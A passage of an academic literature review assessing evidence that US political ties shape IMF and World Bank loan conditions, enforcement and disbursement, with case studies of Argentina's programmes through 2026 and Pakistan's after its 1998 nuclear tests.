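Copelovitch and Powers doubt that researchers have shown American control of the IMF. They object that much of the evidence relies on UN votes, which measure agreement about UN resolutions. A country may agree with the United States without being useful to it, while Egypt and Pakistan matter a great deal to Washington and often vote against it. General Assembly resolutions are not binding, so a government risks little by voting with the United States, and its vote doesn't show what it would do for the United States when the stakes were higher.

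Across IMF programmes since the early 1980s, a borrower's distance from the United States in UN votes has almost no correlation with the size of its loan (−0.07) or the burden of its conditions (−0.03). By themselves, these simple correlations are weak evidence against political influence, because borrowers differ enormously in what they need, and a comparison that ignores those differences could easily hide a real effect.

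Copelovitch and Powers make their stronger argument by comparing each borrower's treaties and memberships in international organisations with those of the United States, because ratifying and joining are lasting commitments. These measures of closeness reflect something different from UN votes. In the full treaty data, the correlation between this kind of distance from the United States and distance in UN voting is only about 0.19.

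With the new measures, the apparent American effect on who gets a loan and how large it is became mixed, and in some cases reversed, with countries further from the United States more likely to start a programme and receiving larger ones. Copelovitch and Powers also replaced distance from the United States with average distance from five major shareholders (the United States, Germany, Japan, Britain and France), which often explained the outcomes just as well. Since these governments tend to want the same things, what looks like IMF favouritism towards countries close to the United States may be favouritism towards countries close to all its leading shareholders.

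Using data on 159 countries from 1974 to 2014, they found that a country whose UN votes were one standard deviation further from those of the United States was about 3.5 percentage points less likely to start an IMF programme in a given year. When they measured distance from the five shareholders instead, the figure was 4.5 points, and the model fitted slightly better. Neither distance had any clear link with loan size.

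Their results on conditions support the older research much more. In a sample of 104 countries between 1980 and 2014, a country one standard deviation further from the United States in UN votes had about 9.8 more points on a weighted count of conditions. For average distance from the five shareholders, the figure was 5.4 points and could have been due to chance. Here the American measure fitted better than the five-shareholder average. Council members scored about nine points lower than other borrowers, whichever distance measure was in the model. The weighting makes it hard to translate these points into actual conditions, but the direction is the same as in Dreher and colleagues' work.

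So the challenge is most serious for claims about who gets loans and how much. It is less serious for claims about loan terms, particularly claims based on a Council seat, which Copelovitch and Powers did not set out to dispute.

Their new measures are also open to doubt. They prefer treaties and memberships partly because these change slowly, but their method compares each country with itself over time, and a measure that hardly changes provides little variation to compare. Slow-moving commitments are also a poor match for Stone's theory that the United States intervenes in emergencies and then steps back. A country's airbase can suddenly become essential without any change in the country's treaties. The United States has also stayed out of some treaties that most of its allies have joined, such as the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, so a loyal ally can look distant on this measure.

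Copelovitch and Powers add that the United States can help a country before the IMF does, through its own loan or a currency swap between central banks. They think other members worry less about the United States acting alone than about it turning to the IMF before using its own money. A study of IMF programmes would miss friendly countries that the United States had already rescued, so it might understate American influence over the world economy and overstate it inside the IMF.

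| Study | Lender and years | More UN votes with the United States | More American aid | Security Council seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreher and Jensen | IMF, 1997–2003 | Fewer conditions | Not tested | Not tested |
| Stone | IMF, 1992–2002 | No detectable effect | Fewer policy areas, if vulnerable | Not tested |
| Dreher and colleagues | IMF, 1992–2008 | Not tested | No consistent effect | Fewer conditions |
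| Clark and Dolan | World Bank, 2005–2018 | Fewer conditions and policy areas | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| Copelovitch and Powers | IMF, 1980–2014 | Fewer conditions | Not tested | Fewer conditions |

No measure of importance predicts easier conditions in every study that tried it. The seat is the most consistent predictor at the IMF, where both studies that used it found that countries holding it received fewer conditions. But the two studies cover many of the same programmes, so the second is more a check on the method than new evidence.

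### What a count of conditions leaves out

All these studies count either conditions or the policy areas the conditions cover. None directly measures how hard the conditions were to meet.

The number of conditions on a loan does not measure how demanding they are. In the IMF's own database, Dreher and colleagues found a condition that required a government to introduce version 1.16f of a customs computer system. It counts the same as a ceiling on the budget deficit. Suppose Arden, the invented borrower, has to cut its deficit from 6 percent of national income to 3 percent and do nothing else. A neighbour has to publish four reports, appoint an auditor and update its customs software. The neighbour has six conditions to Arden's one, but its conditions are easier to meet.

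A long list of conditions may also show that the borrower is in trouble, rather than that the terms are strict. In 1998, just before its financial collapse, Ukraine agreed to a programme with 227 prior actions and performance criteria, according to Stone. Probably no one expected Ukraine to carry out all of them. Stone suggests that the IMF may also set many conditions so that it has plenty of grounds for stopping the money later.

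The number of conditions also depends on internal practice. Clark and Dolan report that in 2012 the World Bank department that oversees policy loans decided that ten or eleven prior actions were too many and that seven or eight were enough. The average fell, but the counts don't show whether the Bank was asking for less or had started to combine two demands into one.

Counting policy areas solves part of the problem, since a government cannot make a programme look broader by splitting one reform into five steps. But a World Bank official pointed out to Clark and Dolan that a loan covering several sectors is not necessarily more demanding than one covering a single sector. The weighted count that Copelovitch and Powers used has a similar limit, because a weight does not show whether the deficit ceiling was 3 percent or 6 percent.

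The studies have exaggerated the favour if the IMF gives important borrowers fewer but harder conditions, and have missed much of it if the conditions are both fewer and easier. The second seems more likely, since a shareholder that wanted to help an ally would have little reason to stop at reducing the number of conditions, but this is a guess.

The number of conditions still matters, because a shorter list of binding conditions makes an interruption less likely even if no single condition is any easier. Dreher and colleagues' estimate implies that a Council member has about five and a half conditions instead of eight. If a government again has an independent 5 percent chance of missing each one, the shorter list lowers its chance of missing at least one from 34 percent to 25 percent. This helps a government that needs the money, though less than a generous deficit target would.

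### What data would settle the dispute

The most useful addition would be a measure of how much the borrower has to change under each programme. For a deficit target, a researcher would record the deficit when talks began, the forecast if policy stayed the same, and the target. A country that has to reduce its deficit from 6 percent of GDP to 3 faces a cut of three percentage points, however many other conditions the programme includes. Much of this information is already in the letters of intent and accompanying staff papers. Structural reforms are harder to grade, but experts could rate a sample of them without knowing which country each came from.

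Researchers could then repeat the Security Council comparison, using the difficulty of conditions instead of their number. They would also need the date each condition entered the programme and the date of every later revision. These dates would separate terms the IMF set while the country had its seat from terms it set before or afterwards, and would show whether Kenya's light programme of 1996 had anything to do with the Council.

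To find out which shareholders are responsible for easier conditions, researchers would have to measure each major shareholder's interest in a borrower separately and look for countries where those interests differ. If the IMF gives easier conditions to a country that matters to the United States but not to Japan or Germany, the influence is probably American. If it does so only when the country matters to all the major shareholders, Copelovitch and Powers are right that the United States gets its way mainly when the others share its interest.

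The confidential briefs that set the limits for IMF negotiators would be even more revealing. Stone thinks the staff start with the programme they consider right and that Washington intervenes when a valued borrower is in trouble. If he is right, the brief should look ordinary, and the final terms should be softer after contact from American officials. If Clark and Dolan's account of the World Bank also held at the IMF, the brief would already be soft before anyone from the Treasury had called. The IMF does not show these briefs even to its own directors, so its Independent Evaluation Office may have a better chance of comparing them with the final terms than any outside scholar.

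## Are important borrowers punished less for breaking conditions?

When a borrower breaks its loan conditions, even if they are few and easy, the lender has to decide whether to keep paying. In Africa and the former communist countries, the IMF resumed payments sooner for borrowers with close ties to a powerful IMF member. World Bank payments fell when a borrower's economy did badly, but apparently not if the borrower had made concessions to the United States at the UN. The IMF evidence is more direct because it includes the dates when each country lost and regained access to its loan.

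### How long the IMF keeps a borrower waiting

In *Lending Credibility*, Stone followed 26 former communist countries month by month through the 1990s. He measured enforcement by how many months each suspension lasted, and worked out the dates mainly from the IMF's payments. Suspensions were shorter for large countries and for countries that received a lot of American aid. Stone later noted that aid from other governments made no such difference.

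He then studied 53 African countries from 1990 to 2000. He thought Africa was a hard test because its governments had little influence in the world. If powerful states protected borrowers even there, Russia and Argentina were probably not special cases.

Stone used a duration model, which estimates the chance that a suspension ends in any given month. For example, if that chance is 4 percent, a country waits 25 months on average. If a tie to a powerful state raises the chance to 16 percent, the average wait drops to about six months. Stone estimated how much each tie changed the chance among countries with similar economies and domestic politics. He also estimated the chance that a country in good standing would lose access to its loan.

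He used aid and UN votes to look for ties to the United States, France and Britain. He also recorded which countries belonged to the Commonwealth, which links Britain to its former colonies, and which used the CFA franc. France guarantees that currency, and 14 countries share it, most of them former French colonies.

| Tie | Best estimate of the effect on a suspension | With 95 percent confidence |
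|---|---|---|
| Most American aid instead of least | Under 6 months instead of almost 24 | At least 4.7 months shorter |
| Member of the CFA franc zone | Almost 17 months shorter | At least 6 months shorter |
| Member of the Commonwealth | A year shorter | Between two weeks and two years shorter |
| UN votes most like France's instead of least | Not reported | More than 7 months shorter |

French aid, British aid and voting with Britain or the United States made no detectable difference. Stone argues that France had soldiers and commitments across Africa, so it cared about African governments' foreign policies and rewarded governments that supported it. He argues that the United States had no vital interests there in the 1990s and helped the few countries it valued for other reasons. This is plausible, but he had not predicted exactly which measure would matter for which patron.

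The American result probably depends heavily on Egypt. American aid to an African country averaged $32 million, but Egypt received about $2 billion in the early 1990s. Stone's estimate implies that $2 billion nearly triples the monthly chance that a suspension ends, while $32 million raises it by less than 2 percent, so American aid made little difference for a typical African borrower. Egypt fits his theory well, since it used its role in Middle Eastern politics to win debt relief and near immunity from IMF conditions. The CFA and Commonwealth results cover many countries, so they don't depend on a single one in this way.

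Economic performance explained the start of a suspension better than its end. A sharp fall in central bank reserves made a suspension more likely, as expected when reserves are a performance criterion. But reserves, inflation and domestic credit had no detectable effect on how long a suspension lasted. Stone concludes that suspensions begin under technical rules but end for political reasons. However, his economic data do not show how far each country was from its own targets or what the IMF asked it to do before it could draw on the loan again.

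Domestic politics also affected how long governments waited. Those more likely to fall waited longer, by about four months for a one-standard-deviation increase in risk, though the true effect could be close to zero. Far-right governments waited at least four months longer than far-left ones with similar policies and foreign ties. Stone suspects the IMF pushed right-wing governments harder because they were more willing to reform.

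The results offer little support for the view that the IMF was protecting creditors or exporters. Trade made no difference to the length of a suspension. Governments with more short-term debt waited longer for payments to resume, but a lender worried about default should have paid them sooner. However, Stone did not separate debts to American, French or British banks from other debts, so he could have missed favours to governments that owed those banks money.

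### Why favoured borrowers lose their loans more often

Stone's model predicts that favoured countries, which expect short suspensions, will break their loan terms more often. The evidence on American aid in Africa fits this prediction. Stone estimated that a country with no American aid would stay in good standing at least nine months longer than Egypt did when its aid was at its peak.

Counting suspensions can therefore mislead. Suppose that over ten years the IMF suspends an ordinary borrower twice, for 24 months each time, and a favoured one four times, for six months each time. The favoured borrower has twice as many suspensions but spends half as long without IMF money, 24 months instead of 48.

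In Stone's data, the countries that the United States and France watch most closely had the shortest suspensions. They should have had the longest if Vaubel were right that IMF staff neglect enforcement because they like to lend.

This is good evidence against shirking, but it does not prove that officials in Washington or Paris intervened. The suspensions may have been short because IMF staff guessed what the shareholders wanted, as Clark and Dolan suspect World Bank staff do.

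Stone also found no sign that CFA countries stayed in good standing for longer between suspensions. This counts against a more innocent explanation, that they got their loans back quickly because they had given up control of their monetary policy and so corrected their mistakes quickly. If that were the reason, they should also have been suspended less often.

The evidence that leniency led to more breaches is weak for countries with ties to France or Britain. All the measures of closeness to France were associated with shorter spells in good standing, but even taken together they were not statistically significant by the usual standard. Commonwealth members, if anything, kept their programmes going slightly longer. Stone accepts that these results are not strong evidence for his theory, which therefore depends mostly on the evidence from American aid, and so on Egypt.

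Short, frequent suspensions could also occur without a patron's help if a government often missed its targets by a little and quickly corrected the problem. Stone could not rule this out because he had no measure of the size of each breach.

He tested one of the best arguments for leniency, that cutting off a poor country might bring down its government. Africa had 71 attempted coups in the 11 years he studied, but they were no more common in countries without access to IMF money. Cabinet governments, however, lasted at least four months longer, and probably more than a year longer, while they had a programme in good standing. A patron that wanted to keep a friendly cabinet in office would have had good reason to get its loan restored. Some of this difference may arise because secure governments find it easier to keep their promises.

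### Whether World Bank payments follow performance

Kilby's *The political economy of conditionality* examines whether the World Bank paid less when a borrower's policies went wrong. It covers 97 countries that had adjustment loans between 1984 and 2005. The Bank paid many of those loans in tranches, so it could hold money back.

His starting point was the share of a planned payment that the Bank actually makes. In simplified notation,

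paid ÷ planned = *e*^((*a* + *b* × *friend*) × *slippage*).

*Slippage* is how far the borrower has missed its target, and *friend* equals 1 if the borrower is aligned with the United States and 0 otherwise. A borrower with no slippage receives the full payment, because *e*^0 is 1. If the Bank enforces its conditions, *a* is negative and the payment shrinks as slippage grows. If the Bank is more lenient with US-aligned borrowers, *b* is positive and offsets some or all of *a*.

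Outsiders could not see most of these quantities, so Kilby used substitutes.

1. For the amount paid, he used everything the Bank paid a country in a year, including money for ordinary projects.
2. For the planned amount, he used the total value of the country's loans then in progress.
3. For slippage, he used inflation and the change in the official exchange rate. Inflation is often a sign of a large budget deficit, and adjustment loans often required a devaluation.
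4. He counted a country as a friend if it agreed with the United States more often on UN votes that the State Department considered important than on UN votes in general.

Under the last rule, a country that agreed with the United States on 40 percent of important votes and 25 percent of all votes would count as a friend. Such a country usually opposed the United States but sided with it more often on the votes that mattered most to Washington.

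Kilby compared each country mainly with itself over time. When a country was not a friend, an extra 20 percentage points of inflation was associated with about $16 million less from the Bank, out of a typical $119 million a year. It received about $9 million less if it left its exchange rate unchanged instead of devaluing by the average amount. When a country was a friend, neither inflation nor the exchange rate had a detectable effect on what it received.

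The pattern appeared in both halves of the period and in sub-Saharan Africa, but in Latin America it appeared only for inflation. It was absent in years when a country had no adjustment loan, and so had no such conditions for the Bank to enforce. That absence is the best reason to think Kilby was measuring enforcement rather than a general reluctance to send money to countries with high inflation.

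But Kilby never observed a breach, and inflation is a poor guide to one. Inflation of 20 percent might breach one country's programme but be a great improvement for a country where it had been 60 percent the year before. It can also rise because of a drought or higher oil prices. The exchange rate is an even poorer guide in some countries. In 1986 the dollar fell by about 23 percent against the CFA franc because it fell against the French franc, and Kilby's method counts this as a failure to devalue by every government that used the CFA franc.

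Countries friendly with the United States may also have had easier targets, so the same inflation rate could have breached other countries' conditions but not theirs. Kilby doubted that conditions could differ enough to explain his results. Clark and Dolan later found that countries closer to the United States had fewer conditions, which makes the possibility of easier targets harder to dismiss, although the differences were small.

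Finally, friends made up 87 percent of the sample, so the evidence that the Bank enforced its conditions against anyone comes from about 140 of the 1,087 observations. When Kilby removed 30 extreme values, the size of the estimates changed but the pattern remained. His results make selective enforcement likely, but they are a poor basis for estimating how much money it was worth.

### Faster payments before elections

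Kersting and Kilby (2014), in *With a Little Help from My Friends*, later used the Bank's records for 5,367 individual investment loans, which pay for projects such as roads, and 1,014 policy loans. They measured how many months the Bank took to pay out the first quarter of each loan and noted whether the borrower had an upcoming competitive election for its top office.

For investment loans, the time varied with the borrower's votes at the UN.

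| Borrower's alignment with the United States | No election coming | Election coming |
|---|---|---|
| High | 32.7 months | 30.4 months |
| Low | 39.6 months | 41.9 months |

Kersting and Kilby conclude that the lender was helping friendly governments stay in office. The comparison rules out some simple alternatives. If countries aligned with the United States had more competent officials, their payments should be faster all the time, not especially before elections. Any government facing an election wants its money sooner, so that should speed up payments to America's opponents as much as to its friends. The pattern also remained when Kersting and Kilby left out early and late elections, whose dates some governments may have chosen to coincide with a payment.

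In a separate analysis of monthly payments, the election effect was clear only for countries with unusually high or low alignment. For the half or so of observations in the middle of the range, an upcoming election made no statistically significant difference.

This study shows that the Bank has some discretion over when it pays, but not that it forgave a broken condition. The Bank pays out investment loans as the borrower spends money on the project, so payments might speed up because Bank staff ignored signs of corruption or because a friendly government's builders worked faster before an election.

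Policy loans are more like the IMF's loans, and for them Kersting and Kilby found no election effect. The Bank paid out at least a quarter of most policy loans within a few months, so it had little room to pay that part faster. Alignment did seem to speed up later payments. The Bank took about 15 months on average to pay out three-quarters of a loan, and a two-standard-deviation increase in alignment shortened that by five months. This fits Kilby's earlier result, because the later payments were the ones the Bank could hold back if a government broke its promises.

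These are the most recent loans in any of the enforcement studies described here, and the Bank approved the last of them in 2010. Kilby's data end in 2005 and Stone's African data in 2000. Since then the IMF has abolished structural performance criteria, and the Bank has largely stopped paying policy loans in tranches. The lenders may have the same political motives as before, but they now have different opportunities to act on them.

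### A lender where American ties made little difference

In a draft paper, *Informal influence in the Inter-American Development Bank*, Bland and Kilby (2012) found no convincing evidence that the United States helped friendly governments by speeding up the bank's payments to them. The bank lends to governments in Latin America and the Caribbean. The United States should find it easy to help its friends there, because it has about 30 percent of the votes, nearly twice its share at the IMF.

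Bland and Kilby studied 26 borrowers between 1984 and 2008. The bank's board approves each loan but has no formal role in paying it out, so unusually fast payment afterwards would suggest that somebody had pressured the staff. Countries that made more concessions to the United States at the UN seemed to receive more money, but the difference disappeared once Bland and Kilby accounted for the size and age of each country's existing loans. American aid and trade and a seat on the UN Security Council made no detectable difference either.

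Before 1996, governments that received American military aid got their loan money faster. That link was much weaker in later years, and it was unclear when Bland and Kilby split the period at the end of the Cold War instead of in 1996. The most reliable advantage came from a seat on the bank's board, which was associated with payments about 20 percent higher.

Bland and Kilby explain the result with Stone's theory of informal governance. A state with plenty of formal power has less need for informal influence, so the United States can get what it wants from this bank through its votes. They add that the United States backed the bank's creation in 1959 to repair its reputation in Latin America, and so may have been more careful about interfering openly.

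The first part of this explanation is weaker than it sounds. The United States has enough votes to block loans from the bank's fund for cheap lending, but that fund accounts for only about 5 percent of the bank's business. The United States can delay ordinary loans but cannot block them alone. The borrowing countries together have just over half the votes, and the bank's president has traditionally come from one of them. American officials may have found the staff less willing to listen, or borrowers on the board may have protected their own interests. The finding about board seats fits the second possibility.

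The study also did not measure whether borrowers met their loan conditions. It shows that countries friendly with the United States did not generally get their money faster, but the bank could still have excused them more often when they broke conditions.

### Whether investors expect favoured borrowers to get away with it

If the IMF is known to be lenient with certain countries, investors should trust those countries' promises less. *Mixed Signals* (Chapman, Fang, Stone et al., 2015) tested this with the interest rates governments paid on short-term bonds, using monthly data for 66 countries from 1992 to 2002.

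The researchers expected an IMF loan to affect interest rates in opposing ways. The cash makes default less likely and the conditions commit the government to better policies, which should lower rates. But accepting a loan also reveals that the government may be in worse trouble than investors knew, which should raise them. If the borrower has powerful allies, investors may also expect it to break its conditions and face little punishment, which should raise rates further.

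The results broadly fit this account. Borrowers that mattered more to the United States received larger loans with fewer types of condition. Among borrowers with similar loans and conditions, a one-standard-deviation increase in voting with the United States at the UN was associated with interest rates almost 5 percentage points higher in the month the programme began. Rates were 2.3 points higher for the same increase in similarity to the United States in military alliances, and 29 points higher for the same increase in American banks' exposure to the country. However, countries to which American banks were more exposed also received larger loans, which lowered their rates.

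An increase of 29 percentage points is hard to believe as the effect of weak enforcement, and other estimates are similarly large. In one model, the announcement of a programme added 26 points to a typical country's interest rate before counting the benefits of the loan and its conditions. A simpler comparison found no average effect. The larger figure comes from a two-stage method like the one Dollar and Svensson used. Here the method relies partly on the number of countries in IMF programmes at the time, which is assumed to affect a country's interest rate only through the terms of its loan. But trouble in the world economy can lead many countries to borrow from the IMF at once and can also raise interest rates directly.

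The UN voting result is the most reliable because it appeared with and without the two-stage method, but it could have other explanations. The bonds were in local currencies, so their interest rates also reflect the inflation and devaluation that investors expected. Some countries, particularly in eastern Europe, moved closer to the United States during an economic upheaval that would have worried investors anyway.

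Countries that voted with the United States also paid more to borrow in months when no new programme began, though the increase was only about a third as large. Chapman and colleagues take this as a sign that investors were already allowing for lenient treatment in a future crisis. It could equally mean that the upheaval, not the IMF, was raising their rates. A better test would follow the price of a country's dollar bonds around the day the IMF's board excused a breach, because investors then learn about enforcement without also learning about a new loan.

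## Argentina, Pakistan and Russia: the same borrower excused and cut off

Argentina missed its targets in both 2001 and 2025, but its allies and debts changed in between. Comparing episodes within one country can therefore help test the three explanations of leniency. There are very few cases, however, and these three countries are well known partly because the IMF treated them so dramatically. Their histories can show that an explanation fails in a particular episode, but not how often it holds.

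### Argentina from the 2001 refusal to the 2022 loan

Argentina fixed the peso at one US dollar in 1991. By 2000 it was in recession, with large debts in dollars. The IMF approved a loan that year and enlarged it twice in 2001, bringing the total to about $22 billion in September. In return, the government promised to cut its deficit. Tax revenue kept falling, and by late autumn the government was clearly going to miss the target.

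On 5 December 2001, the IMF announced that it could not complete the review and withheld about $1.3 billion. Argentina's president resigned two weeks later amid deadly riots. The country then defaulted on its bonds, and in January it gave up its fixed exchange rate.

The loan's falling chance of success explains the timing better than political ties or financial exposure. Argentina had been one of Washington's closest allies in Latin America throughout the 1990s. American and Spanish banks owned large subsidiaries there, and the country owed the IMF itself about $14 billion. Neither the ties nor the exposure had shrunk since September, when the IMF added $8 billion to the loan. The Bush administration's Treasury had accepted that increase despite its scepticism of rescues. But in the last days of November, depositors took more out of Argentine banks than the $1.3 billion the IMF was due to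 pay, and the government then restricted withdrawals. The payment would have delayed the crisis very little.

The IMF's exposure to Argentina mattered more after the default. In September 2003, Argentina missed a payment of about $2.9 billion to the IMF. It agreed a new programme with the IMF the next day and then paid. The new loan, about $12.5 billion over three years, was roughly enough to refinance what Argentina owed the IMF in that period. This is close to a pure case of a lender protecting its own money, although the G7 governments also wanted a deal.

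Mauricio Macri, a centre-right president on good terms with Washington, turned to the IMF in 2018 when investors stopped lending to Argentina. The IMF approved $50 billion in June and raised the total to about $57 billion in October, the largest loan in its history. Macri promised to eliminate the budget deficit, excluding interest payments, by 2019. The IMF completed four reviews and paid out about $44 billion.

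In August 2019, Macri lost a nationwide primary so heavily that most observers expected him to lose the presidency. The peso collapsed, and the government postponed payments on its short-term debt and brought back currency controls. The IMF did not complete the next review or disburse the roughly $5.4 billion that depended on it.

The IMF was refusing its largest debtor, which a simple version of the exposure argument would not predict. But Argentina did not have to start repaying principal until 2021, so refusing did not risk an immediate default to the IMF. The refusal fits the friendship argument better, because the money could no longer keep Macri in office. It also fits ordinary caution, since nobody knew what the next government would do.

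That government, under the Peronist Alberto Fernández, was less close to Washington. In 2022 the IMF lent it about $44 billion, mostly to repay the 2018 loan. The IMF's list of Argentine documents shows that Argentina requested waivers at the reviews of December 2022 and spring 2023. Argentina then missed key targets again and asked for another waiver. The IMF's *Fifth and Sixth Reviews under the Extended Arrangement* (2023) attributed the missed targets to a historic drought "along with policy slippages". The IMF paid out $7.5 billion in August 2023.

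These waivers are the best evidence in Argentina's record that debt can lead to leniency without close political ties. The drought is a competing explanation, but it cannot account for the policy slippages or the 2022 waivers.

### The 2025 loan and three missed targets

Javier Milei became president in December 2023. He cut spending sharply, brought annual inflation down from over 200 percent to about 32 percent by the end of 2025, and became a political ally of Donald Trump. In April 2025, IMF staff agreed to lend his government $20 billion over four years (IMF 2025). The loan equaled 479 percent of Argentina's quota, and the country already owed the IMF about $40 billion.

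The payment schedule limited the IMF's leverage over Argentina from the start. The IMF's *Staff Report for the 2026 Article IV Consultation* (2026) shows that 60 percent of the loan was available on approval. After two reviews, Argentina had received 75 percent. Each of the remaining six reviews releases only about 4 percent, so the IMF has little left to withhold if Argentina breaks its terms.

The two promises that matter most here were to build up net international reserves and to keep a primary surplus. Net international reserves are the central bank's foreign currency minus certain debts, so they can be negative. A primary surplus means that the government takes in more than it spends, not counting interest payments.

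| Target | Result | What the IMF did |
|---|---|---|
| Reserves, mid-June 2025 | Missed | Waived the breach in July 2025, paid about $2 billion |
| Reserves, December 2025: minus $1 billion | Missed by about $10 billion | Waived the breach in May 2026, paid about $1 billion |
| Reserves, June 2026: lowered from plus $3.2 billion to minus $8.6 billion | Beaten by about $4 billion | No waiver needed |
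| Primary surplus, first half of 2026: lowered from 8.46 to 6.86 trillion pesos | 6.29 trillion pesos | Staff agreed to the review in October 2026, Board yet to decide |

#### Reserves

When the Board completed the first review, the IMF (2025) said that implementation had been strong and that Argentina had met the other key targets and taken corrective measures. Argentina also asked for changes to later targets, according to the IMF's *First Review Under the Extended Arrangement Under the Extended Fund Facility* (2025). The IMF lowered the reserves target for December 2025 by $6.5 billion, according to an Argentine think tank quoted in Ámbito's *FMI* (2026). That left a target of minus $1 billion, according to Kidd's *Argentina supera revisión del FMI, pese a incumplir una meta clave*.

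Argentina missed the reduced target by $10 billion, much more than the reduction itself. That gap is hard to call minor, so the case for a second waiver depended on corrective action. IMF staff pointed out that the central bank had begun buying dollars every day, had bought about $7.5 billion since the start of the year, and had made the exchange rate more flexible.

The staff blamed the breach largely on Argentines rushing to buy dollars before the October 2025 midterm elections, but they also mentioned earlier delays in building reserves. The economist Guido Zack, quoted by Ámbito, said the government had chosen not to accumulate reserves in 2025 to bring inflation down faster. If he is right, the breach resulted partly from a policy choice.

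The IMF then cut the target for June 2026 by $11.8 billion, according to Ámbito's figures. Its staff said the change allowed for the previous year's shortfall. That is reasonable up to a point, because a country that starts the year $10 billion behind is unlikely to catch up in six months, and keeping the old target would almost certainly have led to another breach.

The change also turned a miss of nearly $8 billion into a success. In October, the IMF reported that reserves had beaten the revised June target by about $4 billion, according to MercoPress' *The IMF urges Argentina to “stay the course” despite doubts over growth* (2026). A researcher who counted waivers would therefore record nothing for reserves in June 2026.

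#### The budget

The fiscal goal also changed. In July 2025, IMF staff projected a primary surplus of 2.2 percent of national income for 2026, but by May 2026 the figure was 1.4 percent. Morales (2026), in *The IMF Third Review Tests a Lowered Argentine Target*, describes this as a cut in the goal. IMF staff called the path "slightly delayed" and said it still fitted the government's rule of balancing the budget after interest. They also said they had revised their estimate of the interest bill. Argentina had also cut export taxes, and its Congress had voted for more spending.

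Argentina's surplus for the first half of the year still fell short, at 6.29 trillion pesos, according to iProfesional's *El FMI aprobó la tercera revisión del acuerdo con Argentina* (2026). That is 8 percent below the lowered target and 26 percent below the original one. In May, IMF staff had written that the fiscal commitment must remain the cornerstone of the plan.

#### The third review

On 27 October 2026, IMF staff and the government agreed on the third review, which would release about $900 million. The Board had not voted by 3 December. It had planned to meet early that month but now expected to meet mid-month, according to Infobae's *El directorio del FMI definirá a mediados de diciembre el desembolso* (2026). The pending waiver concerns the fiscal target, not reserves. The new targets will not be published until the Board approves the review.

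Claudio Loser, who once ran the IMF's department for Latin America, expects the IMF to ease its demands on Argentina. He said in The Rio Times' *IMF Nears US$900 Million Payout to Argentina* (2026) that the IMF can waive missed targets if the misses are small or justified.

Argentina has nevertheless had to wait. The second payment tied to a review was available from 23 January 2026, but the Board did not release it until 21 May. The next was available from 31 July and will arrive in mid-December at the earliest. Repeated short delays, followed by payment and an easier target, look like the "tit for tat" that Stone's model predicts for important borrowers. But some of the delay is routine. The IMF needs time to collect the figures and negotiate, and the second review coincided with its periodic assessment of the whole economy.

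### Whether friendship or debt explains Argentina's waivers

The American interest in Milei's political survival is unusually well documented. In October 2025, with the peso under pressure before the midterms, the US Treasury agreed a $20 billion currency swap with Argentina's central bank. The money came from the fund the Treasury had used to help Mexico in 1995. Trump said publicly that the United States would not be generous if Milei lost, but Milei's party won. The IMF's staff called the American support "unprecedented" and said it had helped stabilise the situation. Argentina drew $2.5 billion from the swap and repaid it in December with a credit line of the same size from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks.

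Washington's direct lending to Argentina proves that it would risk its own money for Milei, but not that American officials asked the IMF for a waiver. A government that lends directly to an ally probably also wants the IMF to keep lending, but IMF staff could have inferred that without being told.

The IMF's financial interest is just as clear. By May 2026, Argentina owed the IMF $57.2 billion, or 34.4 percent of its outstanding credit, Kidd reported. The debt had grown by 36 percent in twelve months, according to MercoPress' *IMF approves second review of Argentina program, unlocking US$1 billion disbursement* (2026). IMF staff wrote that Argentina's ability to repay was subject to "exceptional risks" and expected its payments to the IMF to reach 18 percent of the central bank's gross reserves in 2027.

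Milei was carrying out the spending cuts and deregulation that IMF economists usually recommend. Staff who believed in his programme also had a defensible reason to forgive a missed reserves target, regardless of Argentina's debt to the IMF or Milei's ties to Trump.

All three explanations therefore predict the waivers of July 2025 and May 2026. The amounts that moved between Argentina and the IMF are more informative. These are the IMF staff's May 2026 figures, in billions of dollars.

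| Year | IMF pays Argentina | Principal Argentina owes the IMF that year | Interest and charges Argentina owes the IMF that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| 2025 | 14.4 | 0 | 3.1 |
| 2026 (projected) | 1.9 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| 2027 (projected) | 1.7 | 4.4 | 3.4 |

In 2025, Argentina owed the IMF about $3 billion in interest and no principal, and the IMF lent it more than four times that sum. If the IMF had only wanted to keep its old loans current, it could have lent far less. It may have lent the extra money to help Argentina return to the bond market before the heavy repayments of 2027 to 2030, but this greatly increased the amount it could lose. Argentina's friendship with Washington, or the IMF staff's faith in Milei, explains the size of the 2025 loan better than fear that the old debt would go unpaid.

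Argentina is due to become a net payer to the IMF in 2026, paying more than twice what it receives that year and over four times what it receives in 2027. About $800 million in interest was due in early November 2026, according to iProfesional, followed by $332 million of principal in December and $873 million of interest in February, according to La Nación's *El directorio del FMI tratará a mediados de mes la tercera revisión*. These payments total about $2 billion, compared with the $900 million awaiting the Board's vote.

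Withholding $900 million could frighten investors and endanger the $57 billion Argentina already owes the IMF, so exposure alone would be reason enough for leniency by this stage. But it is hard to tell from the May 2026 review whether exposure or Argentina's strategic importance was the actual reason, because both favoured paying.

The two explanations can also overlap, because political favour can help create a large debt to the IMF. The 2018 loan went to an Argentine government that Washington liked, and it left that government's successors a debt so large that the IMF had a reason to be patient with them too. The same may happen after Milei. A statistical study that holds a country's debt to the IMF constant could therefore miss part of the effect of politics.

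Argentina's presidential election in October 2027 may be a better test of whether the IMF is lenient because Argentina owes it so much or because Washington supports Milei. If Milei loses to somebody Washington dislikes, continued waivers would point to the debt, which will still be outstanding, and a sudden hardening would point to politics. The test would be imperfect, since a new government would probably also bring policies that IMF staff trust less.

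### Pakistan's nuclear tests and the war in Afghanistan

Pakistan's case comes closer to separating the effect of politics from that of Western banks' exposure, because those banks had relatively little at stake there. In 1997 the IMF approved a loan of about $1.6 billion in return for higher tax revenue and a smaller deficit. Pakistan had a long history of failing to finish such programmes, but the money stopped in 1998 for a reason other than a missed target.

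Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in late May, two weeks after India. American law then required the United States to oppose IMF and World Bank loans to both countries, except for basic human needs. The United States did not have enough votes to block an IMF payment alone, but the other G8 governments agreed to postpone such lending too. Pakistan's reserves soon covered only a few weeks of imports.

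The IMF resumed payments to Pakistan in January 1999, more than two years before the country joined the American war in Afghanistan, the event usually credited with bringing the money back. Washington had relaxed its position in November 1998, when nuclear-armed Pakistan was close to default. The programme went off course again in 1999, and the army seized power that October. In November 2000, with Pakistan still under American sanctions, the IMF approved a new ten-month loan of about $600 million. Pakistan completed that programme, something it had rarely done with earlier ones.

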